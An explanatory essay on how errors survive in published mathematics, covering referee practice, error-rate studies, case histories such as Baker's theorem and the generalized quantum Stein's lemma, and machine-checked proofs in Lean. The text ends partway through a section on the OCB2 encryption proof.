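# Long-undetected errors in mathematics, and machine-checked proof as a way to stop them spreading

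## What is a proof, and what does it mean for a computer to check one?

A proof derives a claim, by steps of logic, from definitions and results already proved. An expert reads a proof before a journal publishes it, but readers sometimes find that a published proof is wrong, in some cases decades after other mathematicians began to build on it. One remedy is to use a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle. People use this software to write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check each step. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in the language of such a program is called formalization, and it used to take years of human labour for a single large theorem. AI systems can now do much of this work, and Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, dates the change to this year.

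### Theorems, lemmas and citations

A theorem is a statement that has a proof. One example is that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it is twice some whole number, so we can write the two numbers as 2r and 2s. Their sum is 2r + 2s = 2(r + s), which is also twice a whole number. This argument covers every pair of even numbers, which testing examples could never do.

Longer proofs often use lemmas, smaller results that the author proves first and then uses in the main argument. For example, one theorem says that the square of an odd number is always one more than a multiple of 8 (9 is 8 + 1, 25 is 24 + 1, 49 is 48 + 1). An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k(k + 1) + 1. The lemma is that k(k + 1), the product of two neighbouring whole numbers, is even, because one of any two neighbours is even. Four times an even number is a multiple of 8, so the theorem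 follows.

Once a theorem is in print, other authors use it without proving it again. Suppose someone wants to show that two odd squares never add up to a square. By the theorem just given, the sum is two more than a multiple of 8, so it is even but not a multiple of 4, whereas every even square is a multiple of 4. This author needs only the statement of the earlier theorem and may never have looked at its proof. The Simons Foundation has helped to pay for Lean's development, and its *From Trust to Verification* calls this situation a "trust bottleneck": nobody can personally verify everything that new work requires, so mathematicians rely on people they know and journals they trust.

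### What a referee checks

Trust in a journal depends largely on trust in its referees, the mathematicians whom editors ask to read a paper before publication. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 87 journal editors and 8 people who work for publishers, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. His interviewees put the average time for refereeing a paper at eight to ten hours, but one called 50 hours not unusual, and another remembered doing nothing else for about six weeks. Editors usually ask for only one report per paper because a second would duplicate so much work.

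Referees usually spend those hours following the outline of the argument and checking the steps where experience leads them to expect difficulty, rather than reading line by line. They pass over steps that look plausible. One interviewee had read the first part of a 34-page paper carefully, found it excellent, and "simply believed" the second. Referees tend to read well-known authors less closely than new ones, and they largely trust results that the paper takes from elsewhere. Some editors reject papers that rely on unpublished work, but they require only that a journal has accepted the cited result, not that the referee check it.

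Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee should be "reasonably convinced" of a paper's accuracy, and the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed agreed that the main responsibility lies with the author. Most of the journals they discussed were highly ranked. Several editors thought that refereeing at lower-ranked journals was much less thorough or hardly happened, so typical refereeing may be worse than his account suggests.

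### Four kinds of fault

Referees seldom find a mistake that invalidates a result. Greiffenhagen reports that they far more often reach a step they cannot follow. The reasons for this vary a great deal, as some invented examples using the theorem on odd squares show.

Suppose the author expands (2k + 1)² and writes 4k² + 2k + 1, but continues on the next line with the correct 4k(k + 1) + 1. Any reader who notices this slip can correct 2k to 4k, and nothing else in the paper needs to change.

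Suppose the author reaches 4k(k + 1) + 1 and writes that this is clearly one more than a multiple of 8. The theorem is true, but the written argument shows only that the number is one more than a multiple of 4, because the lemma about neighbouring numbers is missing. Mathematicians call this a gap, meaning a step that the written argument does not justify, whether or not the theorem is true. Gaps are hard to catch because authors leave out routine steps on purpose. A fully detailed proof would be too long to follow, and a step that is routine for one expert may take another a month to work out. When Nick Katz refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he often sent Wiles questions, which Wiles answered easily until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed it when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof. Wiles later found a way round it.

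An author might also include the lemma but state it too strongly, claiming that the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is always a multiple of 4. This holds for 3 × 4, 4 × 5, 7 × 8 and 8 × 9, but fails for 1 × 2. The theorem is still true, because it needs only an even product. Replacing the lemma with the weaker version repairs the paper, but not other work that relied on the stronger claim.

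The same bad lemma would let an author "prove" that every odd square is one more than a multiple of 16. This is true of the squares of 1, 7, 9 and 15, but not of the square of 3, which is 9. The result is a false theorem, which no proof can repair because the statement is wrong.

A referee who gets stuck often cannot tell which of these faults is the cause. In a report that Greiffenhagen collected, one referee wrote of a gap, "I don't know how serious it is." Occasionally the author remains convinced by the proof but the referee does not, and neither has an argument that would persuade the other.

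### A proof that a computer can check

Hales defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that the checking is left to a computer. Van Doorn (2024), in *The internals of Lean*, distinguishes proof assistants from two other kinds of software. A computer algebra system calculates quickly and is usually right. An automated theorem prover takes a statement and either finds a proof or fails. With a proof assistant, the user supplies both the statement and the proof, and the program checks them.

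Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013, and it is now the proof assistant that mathematicians use most. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses Lean mainly because of the size of Mathlib, the main human-reviewed library of mathematics written in Lean. The theorem about even numbers needs nothing from Mathlib. The version below adapts an example from Lean's textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*.

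```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by rw [hr, hs, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a number n to be even if there is a k with n = 2 × k. `Nat` stands for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, `Prop` marks `IsEven n` as a statement that may be true or false, and `∃ k` means "there exists a k such that".

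The next two lines, up to the sign `:=`, are the formal statement, which is the theorem written in Lean's language without its proof. It is named `even_add_even`. It concerns two natural numbers a and b, and assumes that a is even (labelled `ha`) and that b is even (labelled `hb`). The conclusion, that a + b is even, comes after the colon.

Everything after `by` is the proof. The line `obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha` uses the assumption that a is even to get a number r with a = 2 × r, and labels that equation `hr`. The next line does the same for b, with s and `hs`. To prove that a + b is even, we need a number and a proof that its double is a + b. The last line gives r + s as the number, so Lean's remaining goal is a + b = 2 × (r + s).

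The command `rw`, short for "rewrite", replaces one side of an equation with the other inside the goal. Using `hr` turns a into 2 × r, and using `hs` turns b into 2 × s. `Nat.mul_add`, a theorem already in Lean, is the rule for multiplying out a bracket, and it turns the right-hand side into 2 × r + 2 × s. Both sides are now identical, so the proof is finished. It is the informal proof in different notation, except that it cites a named theorem for multiplying out the bracket, a step that a human reader does without noticing.

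### What the kernel decides

Commands such as `obtain`, `exact` and `rw` are tactics, instructions for building a proof. They produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in a much sparser language. Lean then passes the term to its kernel, the small part of the program that checks whether a proof follows from the rules of logic. The kernel rejects any term that does not prove the statement, regardless of how plausible its steps seem or how well regarded its author is.

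The tactics do not have to be trustworthy, because the kernel examines the finished term. *The Lean Language Reference*, Lean's official manual, says that a faulty tactic can at worst produce a confusing error message. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, the kernel is kept small and separate so that users can have elaborate tools for writing proofs without having to rely on those tools being correct. Whoever or whatever wrote the proof does not have to be trustworthy either, since a proof from an AI system goes through the same check as one from a professor.

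If the last line above had r × s instead of r + s, Lean would return an error. It would also reject the faulty versions of the odd-squares proof. The equation with 2k in place of 4k would not hold. Where the proof used "clearly" to skip a step, Lean would display an unsolved goal, that k(k + 1) is even, which someone would then have to prove. Nobody could finish a proof of the lemma about multiples of 4 or the theorem about multiples of 16. But an unsolved goal looks much the same whether the missing step is easy, hard or impossible, so a mathematician still has to find out which it is.

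Lean also lets people postpone that work. The word `sorry` marks a missing proof:

```
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

Lean accepts this file but prints the warning `declaration uses 'sorry'`. The Lean community's *Mathlib Manual* describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder, useful for outlining a long proof before filling in the parts. It closes any goal, so Lean would accept a theorem stating that 2 = 3 with the same warning. As a second check, the command `#print axioms even_add_even` lists the axioms behind the theorem. For this version, the list contains `sorryAx`, Lean's internal name for the missing proof. `sorryAx` also appears in the list for any later theorem that depends on this one.

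An axiom is a statement that a formal development assumes without proof. Lean has three standard axioms for ordinary mathematics, including the principle that two statements which imply each other are equal. Users can add more. *The Math Is Haunted* (2025), on the programming blog overreacted, adds the axiom 2 = 3 and then proves 2 + 2 = 6 in two short lines, by replacing every 2 with a 3 to get 3 + 3 = 6, which is correct arithmetic. The kernel accepts the proof because each step follows from the assumptions. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. It can only track which proofs use them.

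### What is left to people

Checking that a proof is valid is different from checking that it proves the right thing. Lean will accept `IsEven (a + b + 1)` as the conclusion of a statement about two even numbers because it is well-formed, but it is false, so no proof of it will pass. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, stresses this distinction because mathematicians habitually use "theorem" for both the statement and the proof. People choose the definitions and the formal statement, and they have to judge whether that statement is faithful to the informal one. If it isn't, the kernel has certified a different theorem.

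The statement is usually much shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its proof runs to more than a hundred pages. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes that the kernel check the proof and a person examine only the statement, so that people can oversee AI systems that write more than anyone can read. The kernel's check doesn't show whether a theorem was worth proving. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, and that journals will still need people to decide what is interesting.

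Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. Some of its results are theorems, which a proof assistant could in principle check, but much of the field consists of experiments on trained systems and informal arguments about how AI systems will behave. Its papers build on one another as mathematical papers do, which raises the question of how much of the field can be formalized.

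## How often are published proofs wrong, and how long do the errors last?

No one appears to have checked a random sample of published proofs, so nobody knows what fraction of them is wrong. In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern describes nearly all discussion of the question, including his own, as anecdotal. For about ten years, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport gave talks putting the figure at one paper in three, based on evidence from a single reviewer.

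### One reviewer's papers

George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley, reviewed published papers for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022), Bergman was one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully. He showed Lamport the 51 reviews he had written by the early 1990s, and Lamport judged that 17 of them, a third, reported an error.

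Lamport counted as an error any false statement in a proof or result that the author had believed. This definition excludes misprints, such as the 2k that should have been 4k in the proof about odd squares, but includes the false lemma that the product of two consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 4. Taken literally, it also excludes gaps where the author skips a step that happens to be true, so a count that included them could be higher.

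Lamport said in his talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he corrected this to incorrect proofs or theorems. Of the 51 papers, 17 were faulty, but only 8 (16%) had a wrong result. By then he had also gone through all 84 of Bergman's reviews, of which 28 (a third) reported an error and 11 (13%) reported a wrong result. The 2022 version, which Lamport last changed in December 2023, has the same counts.

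Even a random sample of 51 papers would give only a rough estimate of the true error rate. With 17 faulty papers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 22% to 47%. It contains every rate p for which 17 lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number of faulty papers, 51p, where the standard deviation is √(51p(1 − p)). At p = 22%, for example, the expected number is 11.2 and the standard deviation is 3.0, so 17 is right at the upper limit. With all 84 reviews, the interval is 24% to 44%.

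These intervals allow only for chance, and the papers Bergman reviewed were not a random sample, since they all came from his own area, which is mostly ring theory, a branch of algebra. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but he has no data on them. The papers were also not independent of one another. Two of the theorems were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Deciding what an author believed is also a matter of judgement. Lamport finds some reassurance in having counted 17 errors on two occasions about 25 years apart, but the second time he was undecided about one review and classified it as error-free so that the total would match. Bergman may also have missed errors, which would make the true rate in these papers higher.

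### Counts made with AI

AI systems can read far more papers than Bergman could. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, ran one over tens of thousands of mathematics papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. The system reported errors in 11.4% of papers on dynamical systems, 9.6% in numerical analysis and 3.6% in geometric topology. These rates are unstable, since Rivin's first version, dated ten days earlier, gave 6.5% for geometric topology from a much larger set of papers. Rivin also does not say how often a mathematician agreed with the system. The system reported faults in seven papers by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, but in four of those cases its own argument was also judged wrong.

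A raw count of the errors that AI checkers report could be too high or too low. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested two AI checkers on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a specific mistake. Each checker missed roughly 40% of these mistakes, even after eight attempts at each paper. Both also reported several errors per paper that matched none of the known ones, though some of these may have been real mistakes that nobody had recorded.

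*To Err Is Human* (2025) did include a human check, but it studied papers about AI rather than pure mathematics. An AI checker examined 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal and reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. Most of these mistakes were minor. The share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake was 24%, 31% or 36%, depending on the venue. Human experts checked 316 of the reported mistakes and confirmed 263 (83%). The shares are similar to Lamport's third, but this is probably a coincidence, since the field and the definition of a mistake are both different.

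The most careful recent evidence for pure mathematics concerns the statements of theorems. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand Lean versions of the main theorems from 50 papers published in this leading journal since 2020. They then asked AI models to compare each formal statement with the paper. In seven of the papers, the printed theorem was false because an assumption was missing. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava needs n to be at least 3 and fails for n = 2. Another, by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, needs a set to be non-empty, but the paper omits this condition.

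Browning and colleagues call nearly all of these slips trivial, and Lamport would probably not have counted them. By 2 October 2026, other teams had proved 40 of the 50 statements in Lean, in their corrected form. At least those 40 theorems are therefore true, but their printed proofs may still be wrong, because a Lean proof may take a different route. The sample also favours theorems that are easy to state in Lean, and most mathematics appears in less selective journals.

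Mathematics that has not been reviewed by a journal seems to contain more mistakes. FrontierMath is a set of 350 problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI systems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that Epoch AI, which publishes FrontierMath, reviewed the set in 2026 and had to revise 135 problems and remove 12, together 42% of the total. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI checker called OSVerify, which found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven preprints released by OpenAI. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. OSVerify also found an error in an early draft of an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after twelve rounds of checking by other AI models had found nothing.

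### Ten cases

The evidence on how long errors stay in print is a collection of individual cases, since an error rate doesn't measure this. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of such cases, *Proof errors*. In *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), Brent describes mistakes by famous mathematicians, by authors whose work he checked, and by himself.

The oldest cases in the table concern the four-colour theorem, the result that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 and Peter Guthrie Tait published another in 1880. The error in each went unnoticed for 11 years. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem in 1976, using a computer and some of Kempe's ideas.

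| Work | Published | Fault public | Years | How it came out | What became of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kempe, four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890 | 11 | Percy Heawood refuted the proof | True, proved in 1976 |
| Tait, four-colour theorem | 1880 | 1891 | 11 | Julius Petersen refuted the proof | True, proved in 1976 |
| Erdős, on the number of different entries in a multiplication table | 1960 | 1980 | 20 | Karl Norton noticed a misapplied result | True, Erdős and Sárközy repaired the proof |
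| Brent, formula used to analyse an algorithm | 1976 | 1997 | 21 | Donald Knuth was revising a textbook | False, but one extra term corrects it |
| Nakamura and Uhlmann, in *Inventiones Mathematicae* | 1994 | 2003 | 9 | The authors withdrew the claim | Still unproved in 2003 |
| Alesker, in the *Annals of Mathematics* | 1999 | 2007 | 8 | The author withdrew the claim | Unknown in 2007 |
| Biss | 2002 | 2017 | 15 | The author retracted the paper | Withdrawn with the paper |
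| Biss and Farb, in *Inventiones Mathematicae* | 2005 | 2009 | 4 | The authors withdrew the claim | An open problem in 2009 |
| Brams, Jones and Klamler, on dividing a cake fairly | 2006 | 2008 | 2 | Theodore Hill published counterexamples | Several claims false |
| Vassilev-Missana, identity about prime numbers | 2016 | 2021 | 5 | Brent was checking a later preprint | False |

Where authors withdrew a claim, the table uses the year they withdrew it, though specialists may have known of the error earlier. Daniel Biss also published a paper in the *Annals* in 2003 that had a serious gap. Nikolai Mnëv described the gap in 2007, but Biss's correction only appeared in 2009.

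In several of these cases the authors could not say whether their theorem was true. Semyon Alesker's notice reads, "We do not know if Theorem A is true." Gen Nakamura and Gunther Uhlmann wrote that they had been unable to prove the general result they had announced. Gwern's impression is that a flawed proof of a true claim is much more common than a false claim. Bergman's reviews support this, since he reported no wrong result in 17 of the 28 faulty papers.

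### Two faulty steps

Mariana Vassilev-Missana's theorem appeared in a refereed journal. It says that an equation holds between certain infinite sums for every whole-number exponent above 1. The smallest case, with exponent 2, is enough to show what went wrong. Let ζ(2) be the sum of 1/n² over all positive whole numbers n. Let P(2) be the sum of 1/p² over the prime numbers only, and P(4) the sum of 1/p⁴ over the primes. The theorem says that

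2/ζ(2) = 2 − 2P(2) + P(2)² − P(4).

A formula of Euler's gives 1/ζ(2) as a product with one bracket for each prime:

1/ζ(2) = (1 − 1/2²)(1 − 1/3²)(1 − 1/5²)(1 − 1/7²)…

Multiplying out the brackets gives 1, then −1/n² for every prime n, +1/n² for every product of two different primes (6, 10, 14 and so on), −1/n² for every product of three different primes (30, 42, 66 and so on), and continues this way without end. The left-hand side of the theorem is twice this expansion.

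On the right-hand side, squaring P(2) gives 1/(pq)² twice for every pair of different primes p and q, and 1/p⁴ once for each prime p. Subtracting P(4) removes the 1/p⁴ terms. The right-hand side is therefore twice the expansion above, but only up to the products of two primes. The left-hand side contains the term −2/30², because 30 = 2 × 3 × 5, but the right-hand side has no such term. As Brent puts it, the author failed to consider numbers with more than two different prime factors.

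A short computer program would have shown that something was wrong without this algebra, since the left-hand side is about 1.2159 and the right-hand side about 1.2230. Brent found the fault only because Léo Agélas sent him a preprint in March 2021 that claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The preprint's central lemma extended the 2016 theorem.

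A numerical check did not save Brent himself. His 1976 paper analysed the binary Euclidean algorithm, a way of finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. One of its lemmas gave a formula for the function

f(x) = (1/2)/(1 + 2x) + (1/4)/(1 + 4x) + (1/8)/(1 + 8x) + …

Brent assumed that f(x) had the form γ(x) log x + δ(x), where γ and δ are functions that behave well near zero. He correctly worked out what γ and δ would then have to be, but f does not have that form. The true formula contains one more term, x times a function that rises and falls regularly as log x changes and never exceeds 8 trillionths. Brent had compared the two sides of his formula on a computer that worked to only about eight decimal places, too few to reveal the difference.

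Other papers cited Brent's paper several times over the next 21 years. In 1997, while Donald Knuth was preparing a new edition of *The Art of Computer Programming*, he and Brent each calculated a constant that gives the average number of steps the algorithm takes. Their answers agreed to 13 decimal places and then differed. Knuth's value was wrong because he had relied on the faulty results in Brent's paper, while Brent had used a more direct method that avoided them. Philippe Flajolet and Brigitte Vallée derived the formula with the missing term, and the corrected constant was ready just in time for the new edition.

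### Why the delays mislead

The delays in the table range from 2 to 21 years, with a median of 10. These figures do not estimate how long a typical error lasts, because a delay can be measured only once someone has found the error. Errors that nobody has found could be older than any in the table. Recent papers also cannot have long delays yet. An error published in 2016 could have gone undetected for at most ten years by 2026.

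An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose readers have a 3% chance each year of finding the error in a faulty paper, whatever the paper's age, so that errors last about 33 years on average. By 2026, readers would have found the errors in about 26% of the faulty papers from 2016, after an average of about 5 years, and in about 78% of those from 1976, after an average of about 19 years. Someone who compared these two averages might conclude that mathematicians now catch errors four times as fast, although the yearly chance of finding one had stayed the same.

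The same effect skews lists of errors toward old examples. Bernstein complains that a better-known online list consists mainly of such examples and so gives the impression that the problem has gone away. His own list includes many errors from this century. One is in a 2004 proof about OCB2, an encryption scheme that became an international standard. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found the error and showed that practical attacks on the scheme were possible.

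Lists of known errors also favour those that someone had a reason to look for. Cook cites the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who compares most papers to leaves on a tree because no one reads them or uses them to prove anything else. More people examine the papers that support later work. If that is right, most undiscovered errors are in papers that few people depend on. Exceptions include a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961, which many mathematicians used before Amnon Neeman found a counterexample in 2002.

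### Why errors last

A published error has already passed a referee, and referees concentrate on the steps they expect to be difficult. In economics, few referees seem to read proofs at all, an economic theorist writes in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026). There are also more papers to check. Researchers submitted 284,486 papers to arXiv across all subjects in 2025, 53% more than in 2022, according to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of AI models.

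An author's reputation can also make readers hesitate to call something a mistake. In 1888 Henri Poincaré submitted a paper on the motion of the planets to a competition sponsored by the King of Sweden, and won. Edvard Phragmén, who was preparing the paper for the journal *Acta Mathematica*, could not follow some passages. Brent quotes him as saying that he would have called one of them a great mistake if the author had been anyone else. Poincaré admitted the error in December 1889, after the journal had printed the paper and begun to send it out. The editor recalled almost all the copies, and Poincaré paid for the reprinting, which cost more than the prize. Correcting the error led him to discover chaos, the extreme sensitivity of some systems to their starting conditions.

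Many authors who find a mistake in their published work today never publish a correction in the journal. Lamport found one earlier attempt to measure errors, a 2013 article in which Joseph Grcar counted the papers that had a published correction. Grcar noted that authors report few of their errors this way, so his count is a poor guide to how many there are. In *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls describing four substantive errors from his published work in a single blog post, partly because that was easier than writing a separate correction for each journal. He also expected the post to reach more people. Someone who reads only the journal version of a paper may never learn of the error.

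Correcting someone else's paper can be harder still. In December 2006 the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* published an article by Steven Brams, Michael Jones and Christian Klamler on how to divide a cake fairly. In *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting* (2008), Hill objected that the article contained many fallacious arguments and conclusions, and that the society had promoted it to the press. He posted this paper online in July 2008, along with a shorter reply for readers of the *Notices*, *Cutting Cakes Correctly* (2008). The *Notices* ran an editor's note on cake-cutting that year. Hill then wrote a fuller treatment with Kent Morrison, *Counterexamples in the theory of fair division* (2009), "to correct the scientific record". *The College Mathematics Journal* published it in 2010, nearly four years after the original article.

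Bernstein cites Hill's experience as evidence that the process for correcting published work is broken. Stoimenow (2022) draws a similar conclusion from other cases, and blames the automation of journals and complacency among academics. Both rely on disputes, so they cannot show how often editors deal with a reported error promptly. The table includes several cases in which authors withdrew their own claims in print, two of them in *Inventiones Mathematicae*.

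A published correction may not reach the people who need it. In 1981 Paul Erdős wrote to Brent that a conjecture in one of Brent's papers contradicted a theorem Erdős had published in 1960. He did not mention that his 1960 proof had been wrong, or that he and András Sárközy had published a repaired version a year before he wrote. Brent learned of the repair forty years later, by following a chain of references in a database.

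## What happens to results that rest on a wrong theorem?

An error propagates when later work uses a wrong result as a premise. The later result loses its proof, but it may still be true. Suppose two authors rely on the false lemma that the product of two neighbouring whole numbers is always a multiple of 4. One concludes that the product of any four consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of 8. This is true, because two of the four are even and one of those is a multiple of 4, so a new proof can replace the old one. The other concludes that k(k + 1)/2 is always even, which fails for k = 1. Someone has to check each later paper to find out which results are true.

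### A flawed step in six papers

Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith (2018), in *On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions*, did this for a 1970 paper by I. N. Baker on entire functions, which are given by a power series at every complex number. An entire function is transcendental if its series has infinitely many nonzero terms, as with eᶻ. A region of the complex plane is completely invariant if it consists of exactly the points that the function sends into it. Baker's theorem is that a transcendental entire function cannot have two separate completely invariant regions.

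The proof depends on a more general claim about preimages. The preimage of a region is the set of all points that the function sends into it. Baker argued that if two regions have no holes and do not overlap, their preimages cannot both be in one piece. The theorem would follow, because a completely invariant region is its own preimage.

Baker assumed that each preimage was in one piece and looked for a contradiction. He drew a straight line from a point z₁ in one region to a point z₂ in the other, and chose two curves that the function sends onto this line. At the z₁ end he could join the curves by a path inside one preimage, and at the z₂ end by a path inside the other. The two curves and two paths enclose a bounded area. Baker claimed that the image of this area would have to be unbounded, which is impossible for an entire function. In 2016 Julien Duval noticed that the image can stay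 bounded if the region containing z₂ curls around z₁ and crosses the line again.

Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith proved that the general claim is false, so Baker's argument cannot be repaired as it stands. For the function eᶻ + z, they constructed infinitely many separate regions without holes, each with a preimage in one piece. Their construction does not settle whether two completely invariant regions can exist, so in 2018 Baker's theorem was an open question again.

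The flaw in Baker's claim appears in six papers published between 1970 and 2008. Only one later theorem is now known to be false, a 2008 result by Walter Bergweiler and Alexandre Eremenko that no other paper used. Five other papers relied on the flawed results, but their main conclusions survive. Three of them need only a restricted version of Baker's claim, which Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith proved. The other two don't need the claim if one proof is changed slightly and the other uses a weaker intermediate lemma.

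Three papers extended Baker's theorem to a plane with one point removed, and those extensions must be treated as unproved, as must part of a 2003 paper. No other paper cited the first three. The list may be incomplete, because some of the affected papers also contain sound and influential results, and a great many authors cite them. A 2018 preprint offered a new proof of Baker's theorem, but the same counterexample rules it out because the proof made no essential use of what happens when the function is applied repeatedly.

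### A theory without its main theorem

More work depended on the generalized quantum Stein's lemma, which Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio published in 2010. Lami (2024), in *A solution of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma*, explains it with a device that is supposed to produce pairs of entangled particles. Entanglement is a connection between particles that many quantum technologies use up as a resource. A suspicious buyer runs the device n times and measures the output. If the buyer accepts a small fixed risk of rejecting a good device, the risk of accepting a bad one can shrink exponentially, roughly as e^(−nE). The lemma gives the best possible value of E:

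E = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) × the smallest value of D(ρₙ‖σ).

Here ρₙ is the state of n good pairs, σ ranges over all unentangled states that a bad device might produce, and D is relative entropy, which measures how easily one state can be told from another.

Brandão and Plenio had shown that the buyer's E is also the rate at which one can extract entanglement in a standard form from many copies of a state. The right-hand side of the formula is the rate at which making the copies uses up standard entanglement. If the two rates are equal, the conversion can run in both directions with almost no loss, and a single number determines which conversions are possible, as entropy does in thermodynamics. Brandão and Plenio claimed this for entanglement in two papers, and in 2015 Brandão and Gilad Gour extended the claim to other quantum resources.

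Berta, Brandão, Gour, Plenio and colleagues (2022) reported in *On a gap in the proof of the generalised quantum Stein's lemma* that the lemma's 2010 proof was wrong. One of them had found a mistake in a lemma from a preprint that used the 2010 method on a related problem, and then discovered that the corresponding lemma from 2010 was wrong too.

The proof of the faulty lemma needs an upper limit on a quantity that, in a simple case, is a variance. Take n independent draws from a fixed set of outcomes and consider the logarithm of the probability of the result. According to the proof, the variance of this logarithm divided by n is at most 1 for large n. Suppose there are four outcomes, with probabilities 7/8, 1/24, 1/24 and 1/24. For one draw, the variance is (7/8)(1/8)(ln 21)², or about 1.014. The logarithms of independent draws add up, and so do their variances, so the variance divided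 by n is about 1.014 for every n, above the limit of 1. Berta and colleagues believe the mistake arose where Brandão and Plenio maximised the quantity over lists of probabilities. The calculation lacks a term forcing the probabilities to add up to 1.

Half of the lemma was unaffected, because a separate argument shows that the buyer cannot do better than the formula. Without the other half, the general claim about lossless conversion had no proof. Berta and colleagues used a different theorem to recover the claim for one resource, quantum coherence. They also repaired a proof that had used the lemma directly and concerned squashed entanglement, a measure of entanglement. Several other results that seemed to depend on the lemma did not need it. Nobody had a counterexample to the lemma.

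The first attempt at a replacement proof failed because of another faulty premise. *Generalized quantum Stein's lemma* (Yamasaki and Kuroiwa, January 2024) presented a proof that used new claims from two other papers. Other researchers found a problem with those claims, and Yamasaki and Kuroiwa added a note at the top of their preprint saying the proof was no longer complete.

Two complete proofs followed in August 2024, showing that the lemma was true and restoring the foundation of the theory built on it. One was by Lami, and the other was by Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki in *Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma and Second Law of Quantum Resource Theories* (2024). The proofs used very different methods, and Lami's needed all five of Brandão and Plenio's assumptions, while Hayashi and Yamasaki's needed only three. Mazzola, Sutter and Renner have since closed the gap in the original argument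 as well, according to *Generalised quantum Stein's lemma more robust than ever* (Girardi, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### A theorem that holds where most people use it

Roos's theorem of 1961 was false as he stated it. It concerns sequences of algebraic objects

A₁ ← A₂ ← A₃ ← …

in which each object maps to the one before. The inverse limit of such a sequence consists of all the ways of choosing one element from each object so that the maps send every choice to the previous one. For example, let A₁ be the possible last digits of a number, A₂ the possible last two digits, and so on, with maps that drop the leftmost digit. An element of the inverse limit is then a string of digits that extends to the left without end.

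If every object in one sequence maps onto the corresponding object in another, the limit of the first may still fail to map onto the limit of the second. Mathematicians measure this failure with an object called lim¹, and the failure cannot happen when lim¹ is zero. One common test is the Mittag-Leffler condition, which holds for a sequence of objects Aₙ if, for each n, the set of elements in Aₙ that come from Aₘ stops shrinking once m is large enough. The Stacks project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, proves that this condition makes lim¹ zero for abelian groups, in which the order of addition does not matter.

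Roos stated the result for a much wider range of abelian categories, which are systems of objects and maps that behave in many ways like abelian groups. He required only that infinite products exist and preserve exactness, a standard condition called AB4*. Neeman's 2002 article, *A counterexample to a 1961 theorem in homological algebra*, constructs some strange abelian categories that meet this condition but in which the theorem fails. He wrote it to be easy to follow for people who had used the theorem in their work, and Pierre Deligne added an appendix with another way to see the counterexample.

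Roos published a corrected version of the 1961 theorem in 2006. It also requires the category to have a set of generators, meaning a set of objects large enough to distinguish any two different maps. Abelian groups have such a set, as do most categories that algebraists commonly use. An author who had applied the original theorem to one of these could keep the result and cite the new version. Only results about categories without such a set, or about abelian categories in general, need a different argument.

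### Broken encryption

In cryptography, a false theorem can also affect people who never read mathematics. A security proof typically shows that breaking an encryption scheme would require breaking a simpler component that experts already trust. Engineers and standards bodies choose schemes partly because of such proofs.

OCB2 encrypts a message and attaches a tag, a short code that lets the receiver detect tampering. It is built on a block cipher, which uses a secret key to scramble blocks of a fixed length. OCB2 also adds secret masks to the blocks so that equal blocks look different after encryption. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway published a proof that, if the block cipher was secure, an attacker without the key had almost no chance of reading a message or getting a forged one accepted.

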